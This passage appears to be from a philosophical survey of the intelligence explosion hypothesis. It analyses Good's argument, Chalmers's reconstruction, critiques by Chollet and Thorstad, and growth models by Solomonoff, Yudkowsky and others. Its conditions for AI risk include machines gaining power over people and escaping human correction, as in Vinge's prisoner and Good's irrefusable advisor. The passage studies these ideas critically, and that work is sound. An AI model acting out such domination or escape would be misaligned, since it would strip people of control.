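5. Superior intelligence yields power over people. Wood points to humans, whose extra intelligence has put the fate of every other species in their hands. Danaher regards the link as open to debate, because a machine might be extremely clever and have no means of acting on the world.
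6. The machines' aims conflict with human ones. The machines need not be malicious. Wood compares them to builders who destroy ant colonies because the ants are in the way of a shopping mall. One common argument for conflict is that most possible minds do not share human values. As Danaher points out, it assumes that every possible mind is equally probable, whereas engineers choose what they build.
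7. People cannot correct this in time. Vinge's prisoner with the slow jailers is an argument for this condition, and so is Good's 1970 story of people who follow a machine's advice until they can no longer refuse it. A great deal depends on speed, because a gradual process would leave years in which to notice a fault and repair it.

The responsibility claim has three more.

8. Action now changes the outcome. Vinge thought that people could influence how the singularity begins but could not stop it. Danaher's inevitability thesis, in its strong form, rules out even a friendly outcome.
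9. Acting now beats waiting. Later generations will know more about the machines and may have better tools for controlling them, but some choices may have closed by then. An association founded on Good's advice in 1970 would have had no system remotely like an ultraintelligent machine to study.
10. The duty outweighs enough rival duties to be "primary". Floridi, who calls the whole concern a distraction, would rank poverty and climate change above it. The claim speaks of "a" primary responsibility, so it need not come first, but it must belong among the few that do. Someone who thinks that a few hundred specialists should work on the problem has not accepted this condition.

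One of these ten claims can fail without defeating all the claims after it. For example, the responsibility claim might hold even if ultraintelligent machines were unlikely, as long as the probability was high enough to deserve attention.

### Possibility and evidence

Floridi's best-known objection is that a bare possibility proves little. Some believers argue that if an ultraintelligent machine appeared, people would be in deep trouble. Floridi agrees, but adds that people would be in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared. Others say that such a machine *could* appear. Floridi replies that this "could" means only that the idea contains no contradiction, which is a much weaker claim than when a man who already feels unwell says he could be sick tomorrow. He borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot in orbit between Earth and Mars, too small for any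 telescope to detect. The fact that nobody can disprove the teapot's existence is no reason to believe in it.

Floridi also recalls a colleague who argued that people had once wrongly thought flying impossible, so we should take the singularity very seriously. He answered that the same reasoning would make a case for immortality or anything else. Wood offers a more careful version of the colleague's argument. Lord Kelvin told a newspaper in April 1902 that no aeroplane would ever be practically successful, and less than twenty years later two airmen flew the Atlantic nonstop. Kelvin's mistake is evidence that eminent people can be wrong when they call something impossible, but not that thinking machines are near. Wood uses it only to argue for an open mind about timing.

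Flight and immortality also differ in a way Floridi doesn't mention. Birds were flying in 1902, and human brains think now, but there is no known case of an immortal person. A working example in nature shows that something is physically possible. Human brains are therefore evidence that a machine could match a person, but much weaker evidence that a machine could far surpass one, let alone soon.

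Danaher answered the possibility objection before Floridi raised it. For him, accepting a thesis means assigning it a probability. He thought a 10% chance of an intelligence explosion would deserve serious attention, while the chance that his car will suddenly turn into a shark does not, though he could not say exactly where the threshold lies. Neither event involves a contradiction, so the difference between them must come from evidence, and Floridi agrees with him on that principle.

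They disagree about whether there is any evidence. Floridi asked believers to point to something in current or foreseeable computer science that made ultraintelligence "even remotely plausible", and in 2022 he thought there was nothing. That judgement about the state of a technology can go out of date. Good's own work in statistics provides a way to check it. An observation is evidence for an explosion to the extent that it would be more probable if an explosion were coming than if it were not. If AI systems took over more and more of the work of designing their successors, it would be evidence for an explosion if each round of improvement came faster than the last, and evidence against one if progress did not speed up.

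The 10% in Danaher's reply was an illustration. He declined to estimate the probability of an explosion, though he gave a probability of about 0.75 that machines above human level would be created at some unspecified date. A 10% probability might be enough to support a duty, but a believer who relies on it has given up the likelihood claim as Floridi first stated it.

### What happens when the conditions are multiplied

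Suppose someone wants a figure for the likelihood claim. Let $C_1$ to $C_4$ be its four conditions. The probability that all of them hold is

$$P(C_1)\,P(C_2 \mid C_1)\,P(C_3 \mid C_1, C_2)\,P(C_4 \mid C_1, C_2, C_3),$$

where each factor is the probability of a condition *given that the earlier ones hold*. With 0.8 for every factor, the result is $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$. A person can find each step quite probable and still have to conclude that the whole is slightly less likely than not. To reach an even chance, each factor would have to be about 0.84.

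It is easy to forget the words "given that" and estimate each condition by itself. Suppose each condition can hold only if the earlier ones do. Someone who considers each condition by itself should then give the second 0.64, the third 0.51 and the fourth 0.41, because each figure already includes the doubts about the earlier conditions. Multiplying these figures as if they were independent counts the doubt about the first condition four times and gives $0.8 \times 0.64 \times 0.51 \times 0.41 \approx 0.11$, about a quarter of the correct figure of 0.41.

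Treating conditions as independent can also make the answer too high. If ultraintelligent machines take a century to arrive, the world will have time to build far more computers and power stations, so the third condition is easier to meet when the fourth fails. In the extreme case, two conditions with a probability of 0.5 each exclude each other, and multiplying gives 0.25 when the right answer is zero.

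The number of steps also affects the estimate. A sceptic who divides the argument into eight conditions and gives each a probability of 0.8 gets 0.17 overall. But if two of the eight are halves of what was one condition at 0.8, each half should get about 0.89, so that splitting the condition doesn't change the total. A long list of conditions looks rigorous, but it automatically lowers the estimate unless the sceptic raises the individual probabilities to match.

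Finally, the product covers only one route. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a loop in which AI improves only software, one in which it also improves chip technology, and one in which it improves chip production as well. If the software loop proved too weak, one of the larger loops might still be strong enough. People might also reach ultraintelligence through ordinary research, without any loop. Suppose the first route has a probability of 0.41 and, if it fails, there is a 0.2 chance that another succeeds. The total probability is then $0.41 + 0.59 \times 0.2 \approx 0.53$, which makes the likelihood claim more probable than not.

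Extra routes add less to the overall probability when they depend on the same things. Vinge listed four ways to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He saw having several routes as a reason for confidence, but he also said that the first three depend on better hardware, so a halt in hardware progress would block all three. The 0.2 in the example must therefore be the chance that another route works given that the first has failed, perhaps for a reason that affects the others too.

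The same arithmetic shows why the difference in wording between Floridi's first two dogmas matters. If the three domination conditions also get 0.8 each, given everything before them, the chance that machines arrive by the first route and dominate people is $0.8^7 \approx 0.21$. On these invented figures, the likelihood claim fails on that route, because the chance that machines arrive by it is 0.41, less than a half. The domination claim holds, because a one-in-five chance of domination is surely a major risk. The overall chance of domination could be higher, because machines might also come to dominate people without an intelligence explosion.

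## The logic of the argument, premise by premise

Good called the explosion unquestionable because he thought it followed from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine. If he was right, the only thing left to find out is whether anyone will build the first one. His argument has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. (This is the definition.)
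2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at designing machines.
4. So it could design even better machines.
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first three steps are sound, but the steps from a better designer to better machines and from better machines to an explosion depend on premises that Good didn't state.

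### From a better designer to a better machine

"Better machines" could mean machines better than any that people can design, or machines better than the ultraintelligent machine itself. Good's premises establish only that the ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, but an explosion requires that it also be able to design machines better than itself.

Suppose that intelligence can be measured on a single scale and that the best machine any person can design scores 100. The ultraintelligent machine is a better designer, so suppose it can design machines that score up to 130. If it scores 100 itself, it can design a better successor. If it scores 150, the best machine it can design is worse than itself, and the series stops. Good's first three steps are true in both cases.

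He therefore needs a premise about where the machine came from, namely that it was itself within human designers' reach. Let $I(x)$ be the intelligence of $x$, and $D(x)$ the intelligence of the best machine that $x$ can design. For an ultraintelligent machine $U$ and any person $h$, Good's premises give $D(U) > D(h)$. If some person could have designed $U$, then $D(h) \geq I(U)$ for that person, and so

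$$D(U) > D(h) \geq I(U).$$

The philosopher David Chalmers added the missing premise in his 2010 paper *The Singularity*. He wrote that the machine could design a machine more intelligent than itself "if it is itself designed by humans".

Even this assumes that a better designer can design better things. An engineer who does a year's work in a week is a better engineer, but may end up with the same product. A machine that surpassed people only in speed would greatly accelerate research, but it could not design anything that people could not eventually design themselves.

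### A machine that thousands of people built

Good compared his machine with "any man", not with all men together. Suppose thousands of engineers build it over several decades. Together they can design things that none of them could design alone, so the machine might be a better designer than each of them but a worse one than the team. It might then be unable to design a machine as good as itself.

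François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, made a related point in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2018), he wrote that none of the billions of human brains has designed an intelligence greater than itself, so a single person clearly cannot do it in a single lifetime. This is weak proof, because almost none of those people had a computer or were trying. But if Chollet is right about individuals, Good's comparison with individuals cannot show that the machine could design its own equal.

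Good could have defined an ultraintelligent machine more strictly, as one that surpasses all of humanity working together. The inference would then hold for a machine that a team had built, but the explosion would not begin until a far more capable machine existed.

Another possible reply is that the machine could be copied. A thousand copies of a machine that is better than the best engineer should outdo a thousand engineers, provided that they divide the work just as well and have the same equipment. Yudkowsky gave Chollet a similar answer in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. He thought it mattered little whether there were a hundred agents or one, so long as the whole pursued its goals coherently. But copies need compute, so Good's inference would then depend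 on how much is available.

I think many engineers would say the best reply is that the machine does not have to repeat the decades of work. A new recruit can improve a jet engine that she could never have designed from nothing, because she starts from the finished design. Similarly, the machine only needs to be able to improve the best existing design. This premise is much more modest than the one Good left out, and ordinary engineering suggests that it is often true, but it leaves open how large the improvement will be.

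### A machine that nobody designed

Engineers build a modern AI system by choosing a learning procedure and a large body of data. An automatic process then searches for settings of the system's internal numbers that make it perform well, and the engineers may have little idea how the result works. Such a machine is within people's reach in the sense that they can produce it, but they find it through this search instead of designing it as they would a bridge, so a better designer would not automatically have a better search.

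Chalmers dealt with this by asking whether people can extend the method that produced the machine. He called a method extendible if people can easily improve it and so get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction, the usual way to produce human-level intelligence, is not obviously extendible, since getting better at reproducing does not make the children more intelligent. Copying a brain into a computer is not obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy is still a copy of the same brain. Chalmers thought machine learning was probably extendible, since people could improve the learning algorithm and run it for longer.

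The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that designing something more intelligent than a human would require complete self-knowledge. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers answered that learning and artificial evolution can take routes quite different from human intelligence, so whoever uses them doesn't need complete self-knowledge. A trained machine could train a better successor without understanding itself or the successor.

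This preserves the step to a better machine, but each new generation now needs a training run, with all the computers and time that takes. And if the improvement comes from running the procedure for longer, people can do that themselves, and machines would get better without any machine designing them. Yudkowsky made a similar observation about the board game Go, where programs had recently improved very fast without anything he would call a "seed AI", his term for a first system that starts improving itself.

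Training a machine is also a little like teaching, so a parody that Chalmers heard from a teacher at Berkeley is worth taking seriously. In the parody, a superteacher is one whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a form of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would unquestionably follow. Nobody believes this. Chalmers suggested that people may not know how to teach a superteacher, that a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better, and that the limits of the human brain may make the gains shrink. A defender of Good can answer that engineers can give a machine a bigger brain. This is a real difference between the two cases, but it depends on a fact about machines that is not in Good's definition.

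### Gains that shrink

Even if every machine designs a better one, an explosion need not follow, because the gains may shrink. If the first machine scores 100 and the successive gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, each half the one before, the later machines score 110, 115, 117.5 and so on. The scores keep rising but never reach 120.

If each gain is $q$ times the one before, with $q$ less than 1, the scores approach a limit of $100 + 10/(1-q)$. With $q = 0.9$, the limit is 200. If the gains stay at 10, there is no limit, but progress is only steady. Scores can also grow without limit and still rise very slowly. If the gains are 10, then 10/2, then 10/3 and so on, the scores will eventually pass any number, but they take more than 12,000 generations to get from 100 to 200.

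Popular statements of the feedback loop tend to hide this. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, quotes Muehlhauser and Salamon's remark that when a machine improves itself, "it improves the intelligence that does the improving". That is also true of every machine in the series that stops short of 120. Danaher defines an explosion as each AI creating a more intelligent one "up to some limit of intelligence or resources", a definition that includes even the series with a ceiling of 120.

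*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) observes that Good only implied that the process would repeat. The essay applies "recursive self-improvement" to loops that explode, loops that only speed up progress by some multiple, and loops that fizzle out. That seems the right usage, because it lets someone observe a loop without first deciding where it leads.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers tried to state the argument so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He calls a machine at least as intelligent as an average person "AI", one more intelligent than the most intelligent person "AI+", and one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse "AI++". His argument is:

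1. People will build AI within centuries, unless a "defeater" intervenes.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades, on the same condition.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades, again on that condition.
4. So, unless a defeater intervenes, AI++ will arrive within centuries.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to create them. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion almost trivial.

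Chalmers offered two arguments for the claim that there will be AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the second argument. Only intelligent beings can ask how likely evolution is to produce intelligence, so they will always find that it did so on their planet, even if this was an extraordinary fluke. Chalmers agreed in 2012 that this flaw, along with doubts about how complex evolution is, made the argument from evolution secondary. He measured intelligence by behaviour, as Good's definition also does, and so set aside the objection that such a machine might have no real understanding.

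His case for AI+ is that some extendible method will produce AI, or will soon follow from whatever method does. His case for AI++ is Good's argument with the gap filled. Let $AI_1$ be the first AI+ that is more intelligent than its creator, $AI_0$, and let $\delta$ be the difference between them. Chalmers then assumes what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If $AI_n$ is at least $\delta$ more intelligent than its creator, the best machine it can design is at least $\delta$ better than the best its creator could design. Its creator could design $AI_n$, having done so. If each machine designs the best successor it can, then

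$$I(AI_{n+1}) = D(AI_n) \geq D(AI_{n-1}) + \delta \geq I(AI_n) + \delta.$$

Each step is therefore at least as large as $\delta$, and enough steps lead to AI++. Drew McDermott, another AI researcher, objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule out such a series because they require a minimum step. That is correct, but the definitions don't show that a machine can take a step of that size, so the argument depends on the proportionality thesis, as Chalmers accepted.

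The problem of the team also applies here. A research community will probably create the first AI+, and a machine can be more intelligent than each member without being more intelligent than the group as a whole. Chalmers allows $AI_1$ to be any AI+ that is more intelligent than its creator. This keeps the logic sound, but the series may then start much later than the first machine to surpass the most intelligent person.

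### The choice of scale

The minimum step is also meaningless without a choice of scale. The machines that score 100, 110, 115 and 117.5 could instead be scored by how many times they have halved the original distance to 120. Their scores would then be 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the same machines would improve by a full point every generation, forever.

Chalmers saw the difficulty and required a scale that roughly matches people's intuitive sense of intelligence. He suggested treating $\delta$ as a ratio and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. At a gain of 10% per generation, reaching that multiple takes 49 generations. The proportionality thesis therefore has to hold only for one kind of machine over a few dozen generations, which is much easier to defend than a claim about every possible machine or an unlimited number of generations.

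The induction also leaves open how long a generation takes. Chalmers added a premise that machines beyond human level will run on much faster hardware than brains. The economist Robin Hanson thought the conclusion too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually produce enormous gains anyway. Chalmers replied that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in 300 years, which is far short of the gap between a mouse and a human.

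### Obstacles to the explosion

Chalmers sorted the ways in which an explosion might fail to happen into structural, correlation, situational and motivational obstacles.

| Obstacle | What would go wrong | Chalmers's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Structural: limits | Human intelligence is already close to the highest possible level | It would be surprising if evolution had recently come so close to the top |
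| Structural: no takeoff | Higher levels exist, but people cannot build machines that reach them | People seem able in principle to emulate brains and then improve on them |
| Structural: diminishing returns | Each generation gains less than the one before | Small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what people design |
| Correlation | Design ability grows, but other important abilities do not grow with it | It should at least help in building machines that have those other abilities |
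| Situational | A disaster intervenes, or energy or money runs out | He could not exclude a disaster, but foreseeable energy supplies should last for many generations of machines |
| Motivational | People or machines do not want to build successors, or somebody stops them | Prevention might not work indefinitely |

Chalmers considered motivational obstacles the most likely. Examples include Good's selfish machine, which will not design its replacement, and a legal ban. Chalmers discussed a ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. Their consensus was that the American government would not try to prevent such machines, because doing so would make another country more likely to build them first.

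Chalmers counts a shortage of resources as a defeater, which makes his conclusion conditional on there being enough of them. Every premise could be true, and an explosion might still never happen because nobody could supply the computers and power stations. He admitted that the line between a defeater and a lack of capacity is blurred, since one could also say that a machine without resources never had the capacity to build a successor. Either way, accepting his whole argument does not commit someone to the likelihood claim.

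### Whether intelligence is one thing

So far the argument has treated intelligence as a single quantity. Many people doubt that it is one, and a machine might become much better at some things while getting no better at others. The philosopher Daniel Dennett added that any measure people devise will be too human-centred. Chalmers replied that even a human-centred measure captures something people care about, so an explosion in it would still matter enormously.

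He also restated the argument without the word "intelligence", using the self-amplifying ability that Danaher later borrowed. Let $G$ be an ability, such as programming, that people can build into a machine to a higher degree than they have it themselves. Suppose that whenever $G$ increases, the ability to build machines with $G$ increases at least in proportion. Then $G$ will explode unless something intervenes. Any other ability $H$ will explode along with it if a large enough increase in $G$ always produces some increase in $H$. This version is a good answer to people who object to the word "intelligence". It also shows that an explosion might be narrow, with programming ability rising sharply while wisdom, or skill at making peace, stayed the same.

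Chollet objected more radically that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that "all possible problems" covers an overwhelming number of worlds without any pattern, and that people do not live in such a world.

His example is predicting the tosses of a coin that may be biased. One method always gives heads a probability of 0.73, which is ideal for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of $(M+1)/(M+N+2)$ after $M$ heads and $N$ tails. After a couple of hundred tosses, it does about as well as the first method on that coin, and it also works for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. If the sequence heads, tails, tails keeps repeating, Laplace's rule settles on a probability of one third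 for heads, while a person sees the pattern and predicts nearly every toss. With a fair coin, none of them can do better than chance, but none does much worse.

This answers the objection from the theorem, because some methods clearly are more general than others in a world with patterns. But ranking methods by generality doesn't provide a unit of intelligence. Yudkowsky himself calls this ranking an informal ordering, and the proportionality thesis requires comparable quantities.

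### Whether intelligence depends on its surroundings

Chollet's other main objection was that a brain is only one part of a larger system. In his own summary, reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet says that human intelligence lies largely in civilisation and that the present bottleneck is the environment rather than the brain. He imagined a human brain in the body of an octopus and doubted that it would survive more than a few days. He also pointed to feral children, who grow up outside human culture and do not develop human intelligence.

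Yudkowsky replied that human children have always had other people around them, so natural selection did not favour a brain that could do without them. The brain's need for other people is therefore weak evidence about what an engineer could build. As for the octopus, he expected that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, as they learn to fly aeroplanes. His best example was again Go. No one who had to reinvent the game alone could beat a professional, because human skill at Go depends on a vast store of past games and on other players. Yet the program AlphaGo Zero, starting from scratch and playing only against itself, far surpassed human players in three days.

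AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can sometimes do without the culture that people depend on. But Go has fixed rules and a definite winner, so a program can play millions of games on a computer and get each result immediately. AI research often requires long and expensive experiments.

Chollet seems to argue more convincingly for delay than for impossibility. In an AI Podcast interview (*François Chollet*), he calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing". He expects it not to explode because no system exists in isolation, and improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. This is an empirical claim that could be true of some kinds of research and false of others. The Lifeboat Foundation reposted his essay as *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, a title that fits this argument better than the original.

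### Whether anyone has supported the growth premise

The philosopher David Thorstad concedes much more than Chollet. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which *Philosophical Studies* published online in May 2024, he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. He challenges the premise that growth will be fast and stay fast while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and he lists reasons to expect growth to slow: good ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks appear, physical resources run short, and intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it.

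Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis mainly by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that the difference in their design abilities was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single point in the early history of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that gains would stay proportionate over many generations.

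He also objects that the argument conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could avoid this problem by talking only about design ability, as his restatement allows. But then the example would have to show that Turing's machine was a good designer, and it is not obvious that the machine could design anything, or that the gap between Turing's design ability and an average person's was small.

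Thorstad is right about the Turing example. It supports at most the idea that a better designer sometimes makes a much better product, and Chalmers offered no other support as strong. Chalmers himself said that the prospects for a full-blown singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators focused on it.

Thorstad makes a similar complaint about Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom describes several ways a machine might improve quickly, such as by absorbing the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad finds this improvement plausible but sees no reason to think it would produce a superintelligence, since humanity already has the Library of Congress. As with the earlier series, which stays below 120, one large gain does not imply a long run of large gains.

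None of this shows that the growth premise is false, and Thorstad's later wording comes closer to acknowledging that. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the working paper of November 2022 and "undersupported" in the published abstract. In the published version he still thought it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, but he added that others might disagree. The newer wording fits his criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom better, because a bad argument for a premise is not evidence against it. His case that growth will slow has to rest on the record of past research.

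Defenders can also choose a more modest claim. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a paper defending the hypothesis against its critics, separates a weak version from a strong one and argues that the weak version is much easier to support and nearly as worrying for AI safety. It also offers a mathematical model of when strong growth should occur and cites evidence from machine learning. Chalmers had already suggested how a weaker result could matter. Even if intelligence stopped not far above the human level, speed could keep rising. A machine that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project would transform the world, even if it never had a thought beyond human reach.

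This is a reasonable retreat, but it changes the subject a little, because Thorstad's criticism is about growth in intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that some recent models measure how efficiently AI uses its computers, so the explosion they describe is in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. A great deal of extra labour might be enough to leave people behind. But Good concluded that human *intelligence* would be left far behind, and that requires a further argument that more labour would produce better minds.

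### What logic leaves to evidence

Selmer Bringsjord, one of Chalmers's commentators, thought he could prove that superintelligence is impossible. Such a proof would settle the likelihood claim without any evidence. He argued that a machine limited to the functions an ordinary computer can compute could never create a machine without that limit, so ordinary AI could never lead to AI++. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein may all fall within the limit, which leaves plenty of room within it for machines smarter than Einstein. The theory of computation is about what a machine can compute in principle, which has very little to do with how clever the machine is.

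For the four likelihood conditions, logic does the following:

- *Machines can surpass the best human designers.* This is true by definition of an ultraintelligent machine. A definition cannot show that anybody can build one.
- *Each gain outweighs the rising difficulty of the next.* The series that stays below 120 shows that this doesn't follow from having better designers. Only measurements can show whether real gains shrink, and how fast.
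- *Compute, experiments and energy do not throttle the process.* Thorstad takes a piece of arithmetic from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can be made as fast as one likes and the rest cannot be sped up at all, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Which parts of AI research resist being sped up is a question of fact.
- *It happens in the foreseeable future.* Chalmers's induction counts generations, not years, so it gives no date.

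Good's definition gives the domination claim more support than people usually notice. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses everyone at *every* intellectual activity, including planning and persuasion. A machine that surpassed people only at design might not have that advantage. Whether the advantage would give an ultraintelligent machine power over people is still a question of fact. The definition doesn't specify the machine's aims, so nobody can deduce from it whether they will conflict with human ones. How much time people would have to correct a mistake depends on the speed of growth, which the argument leaves open.

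Whether acting now would change the outcome, and whether it would be better than waiting, are also questions of fact. Only the last of the ten conditions, that the duty outweighs enough of its rivals to be "primary", needs more than logic and measurement. It requires a moral judgement about how much a small chance of an enormous harm should count against harms that are certain but that people could prevent today.

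## Mathematical models of self-improvement

Good never said what quantity would explode, or how fast. Ray Solomonoff, who had spent his career studying how machines can learn from data, specified both in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). In his model, the quantity is the size of the computer science community, which becomes infinite on a definite date.

Let $c$ be the size of that community, people and machines together, and $x$ the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. If $R$ is the rate of spending on machine researchers, then

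$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = ac.$$

The community grows by as many machine researchers as the money buys, and a larger community makes computing cheaper at a faster rate. Solomonoff set $a = (\ln 2)/4 \approx 0.173$, so that a community of constant size would halve the price of computing every four years, which he took to be the normal rate. Together the two equations give

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = R + \frac{a}{2}\,(c^2 - 1).$$

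A quantity that grows in proportion to itself grows exponentially and is finite at every date. Here growth depends on the square of $c$, and $c$ becomes infinite after about 4.6 years if $R = 1$, 11.1 years if $R = 0.1$, and 21.5 years if $R = 0.01$. $R = 1$ means that a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community. Spending a hundredth as much makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth in machines bought comes from the falling price.

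Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of one brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would have cost 100 billion dollars that year, but only 100 million after forty years of falling prices. If somebody had worked out how to program them by then, spending ten million dollars a year would lead to the "infinity point" about eleven years later.

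He didn't believe in the infinity because, he wrote, infinities like this one in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down. He settled for a growth factor of at least 100 in those eleven years. He also knew that the equations were weakest in assuming that the price of computing would keep falling. It had done so only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that they would find more.

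### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Solomonoff's machines get cheaper and more numerous, but no single machine has to get cleverer. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) considered this kind of general speed-up a different thesis from Good's, which he thought nobody had yet modelled formally. He asked about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking a machine gains when it uses its thinking to make its mind bigger, faster or better designed.

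He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A reactor's behavior depends on $k$, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If $k$ is below 1, the reaction dies away. In Fermi's reactor $k$ reached 1.0006, and the output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down. The growth was that slow because a small fraction of the neutrons came late, from the further decay of fission products, and without them $k$ would have been below 1. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had brought $k$ to 1.0006 on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the time each round takes matters as much as the return on it. An AI that has to wait for a new chip factory before it can improve again will improve slowly, even if its return on each round is excellent.

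Yudkowsky sketched three possibilities. In the "fizzle", returns are logarithmic: work $w$ yields an improvement of $\log w$, and reinvesting that improvement yields $\log(w + \log w)$. With $w = 1{,}000$ and natural logarithms, the successive values are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so reinvestment adds almost nothing. In the "combustion", the return on reinvestment, $k$, is slightly above 1, as he thought it had been for the world economy, and AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. In the "explosion", $k$ is far above 1 and the reinvestment loop is fast. His main argument for an explosion was that people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could.

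He attributed the combustion view, roughly, to Robin Hanson, though he noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. Combustion is slow only compared with an explosion, since Hanson had predicted that an economy with machine intelligence would double every month to every year, rather than roughly every two decades as at recent growth rates. Hanson denied that one machine or one small team would race ahead of everybody else.

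Hanson set out his reasons in late 2008, in blog posts that MIRI later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Tools often help people improve other tools, and occasionally a set of tools improves together very quickly. He observed that such bursts usually run out, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He imagined a company called UberTool that plans to keep improving its own tools in private until it can take over the world, and asked what would persuade an investor that it had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

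The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a long head start in what may have been the most self-improving technology of the century, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that effective tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

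Yudkowsky replied that the important factor is how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but did not change their brains. This distinction is fair, and it makes Engelbart's failure weaker evidence about a machine that does the research itself. It does not address Hanson's point about the thousands of small insights, since a machine might also need a wide range of users to find out what works.

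### The growth equation

Neither man's argument gave a number that anyone could check. Economists already had a model of research that could, published by Charles Jones in 1995, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take it as their starting point. In a common notation it is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,E^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}.$$

Here $A$ is the level of AI capability, $E$ is research effort, and $k$ is now a constant that fixes the units. The exponent $\lambda$ measures the penalty for working in parallel. If $\lambda = 0.6$, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With a fixed research staff, each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{\beta}$ times as long as the one before, or twice as long if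 $\beta = 1$.

If AI does the research and $E$ rises in proportion to $A$, the growth rate of $A$ becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Each doubling of $A$ then takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the last, so the intelligence explosion that Good said would "unquestionably" follow depends on whether $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months:

| $\lambda - \beta$ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | All the doublings after that |
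|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 2.5 months | 62 months | Within about 75 months of the start |
| 0 | 1 | 12 months | 120 months | One a year, forever |
| −0.25 | 1.19 | 57 months | 295 months | Ever more slowly, but without limit |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings fit into about 13 months after the tenth. As with Solomonoff's infinity, some limit outside the equation will stop the growth first. In the bottom row, each doubling takes longer than the last, but ten doublings still multiply capability about a thousandfold in under 25 years. A society living through that might not feel that the growth had fizzled. The first two doublings take 22, 24 and 26 months in the three cases, so an observer who measured capability with an error of 10% could not tell at that stage which case applied.

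Solomonoff's equation for the price of computing is the special case in which $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, which means that researchers never get in each other's way and ideas never get harder to find. In an afterthought to his paper, he suggested that even this was too cautious, because a machine with $n$ times the capacity should do much more than $n$ times the science. Its parts would share all their knowledge, while two scientists can only talk. Later modellers have mostly assumed that researchers do get in each other's way and that ideas do get harder to find.

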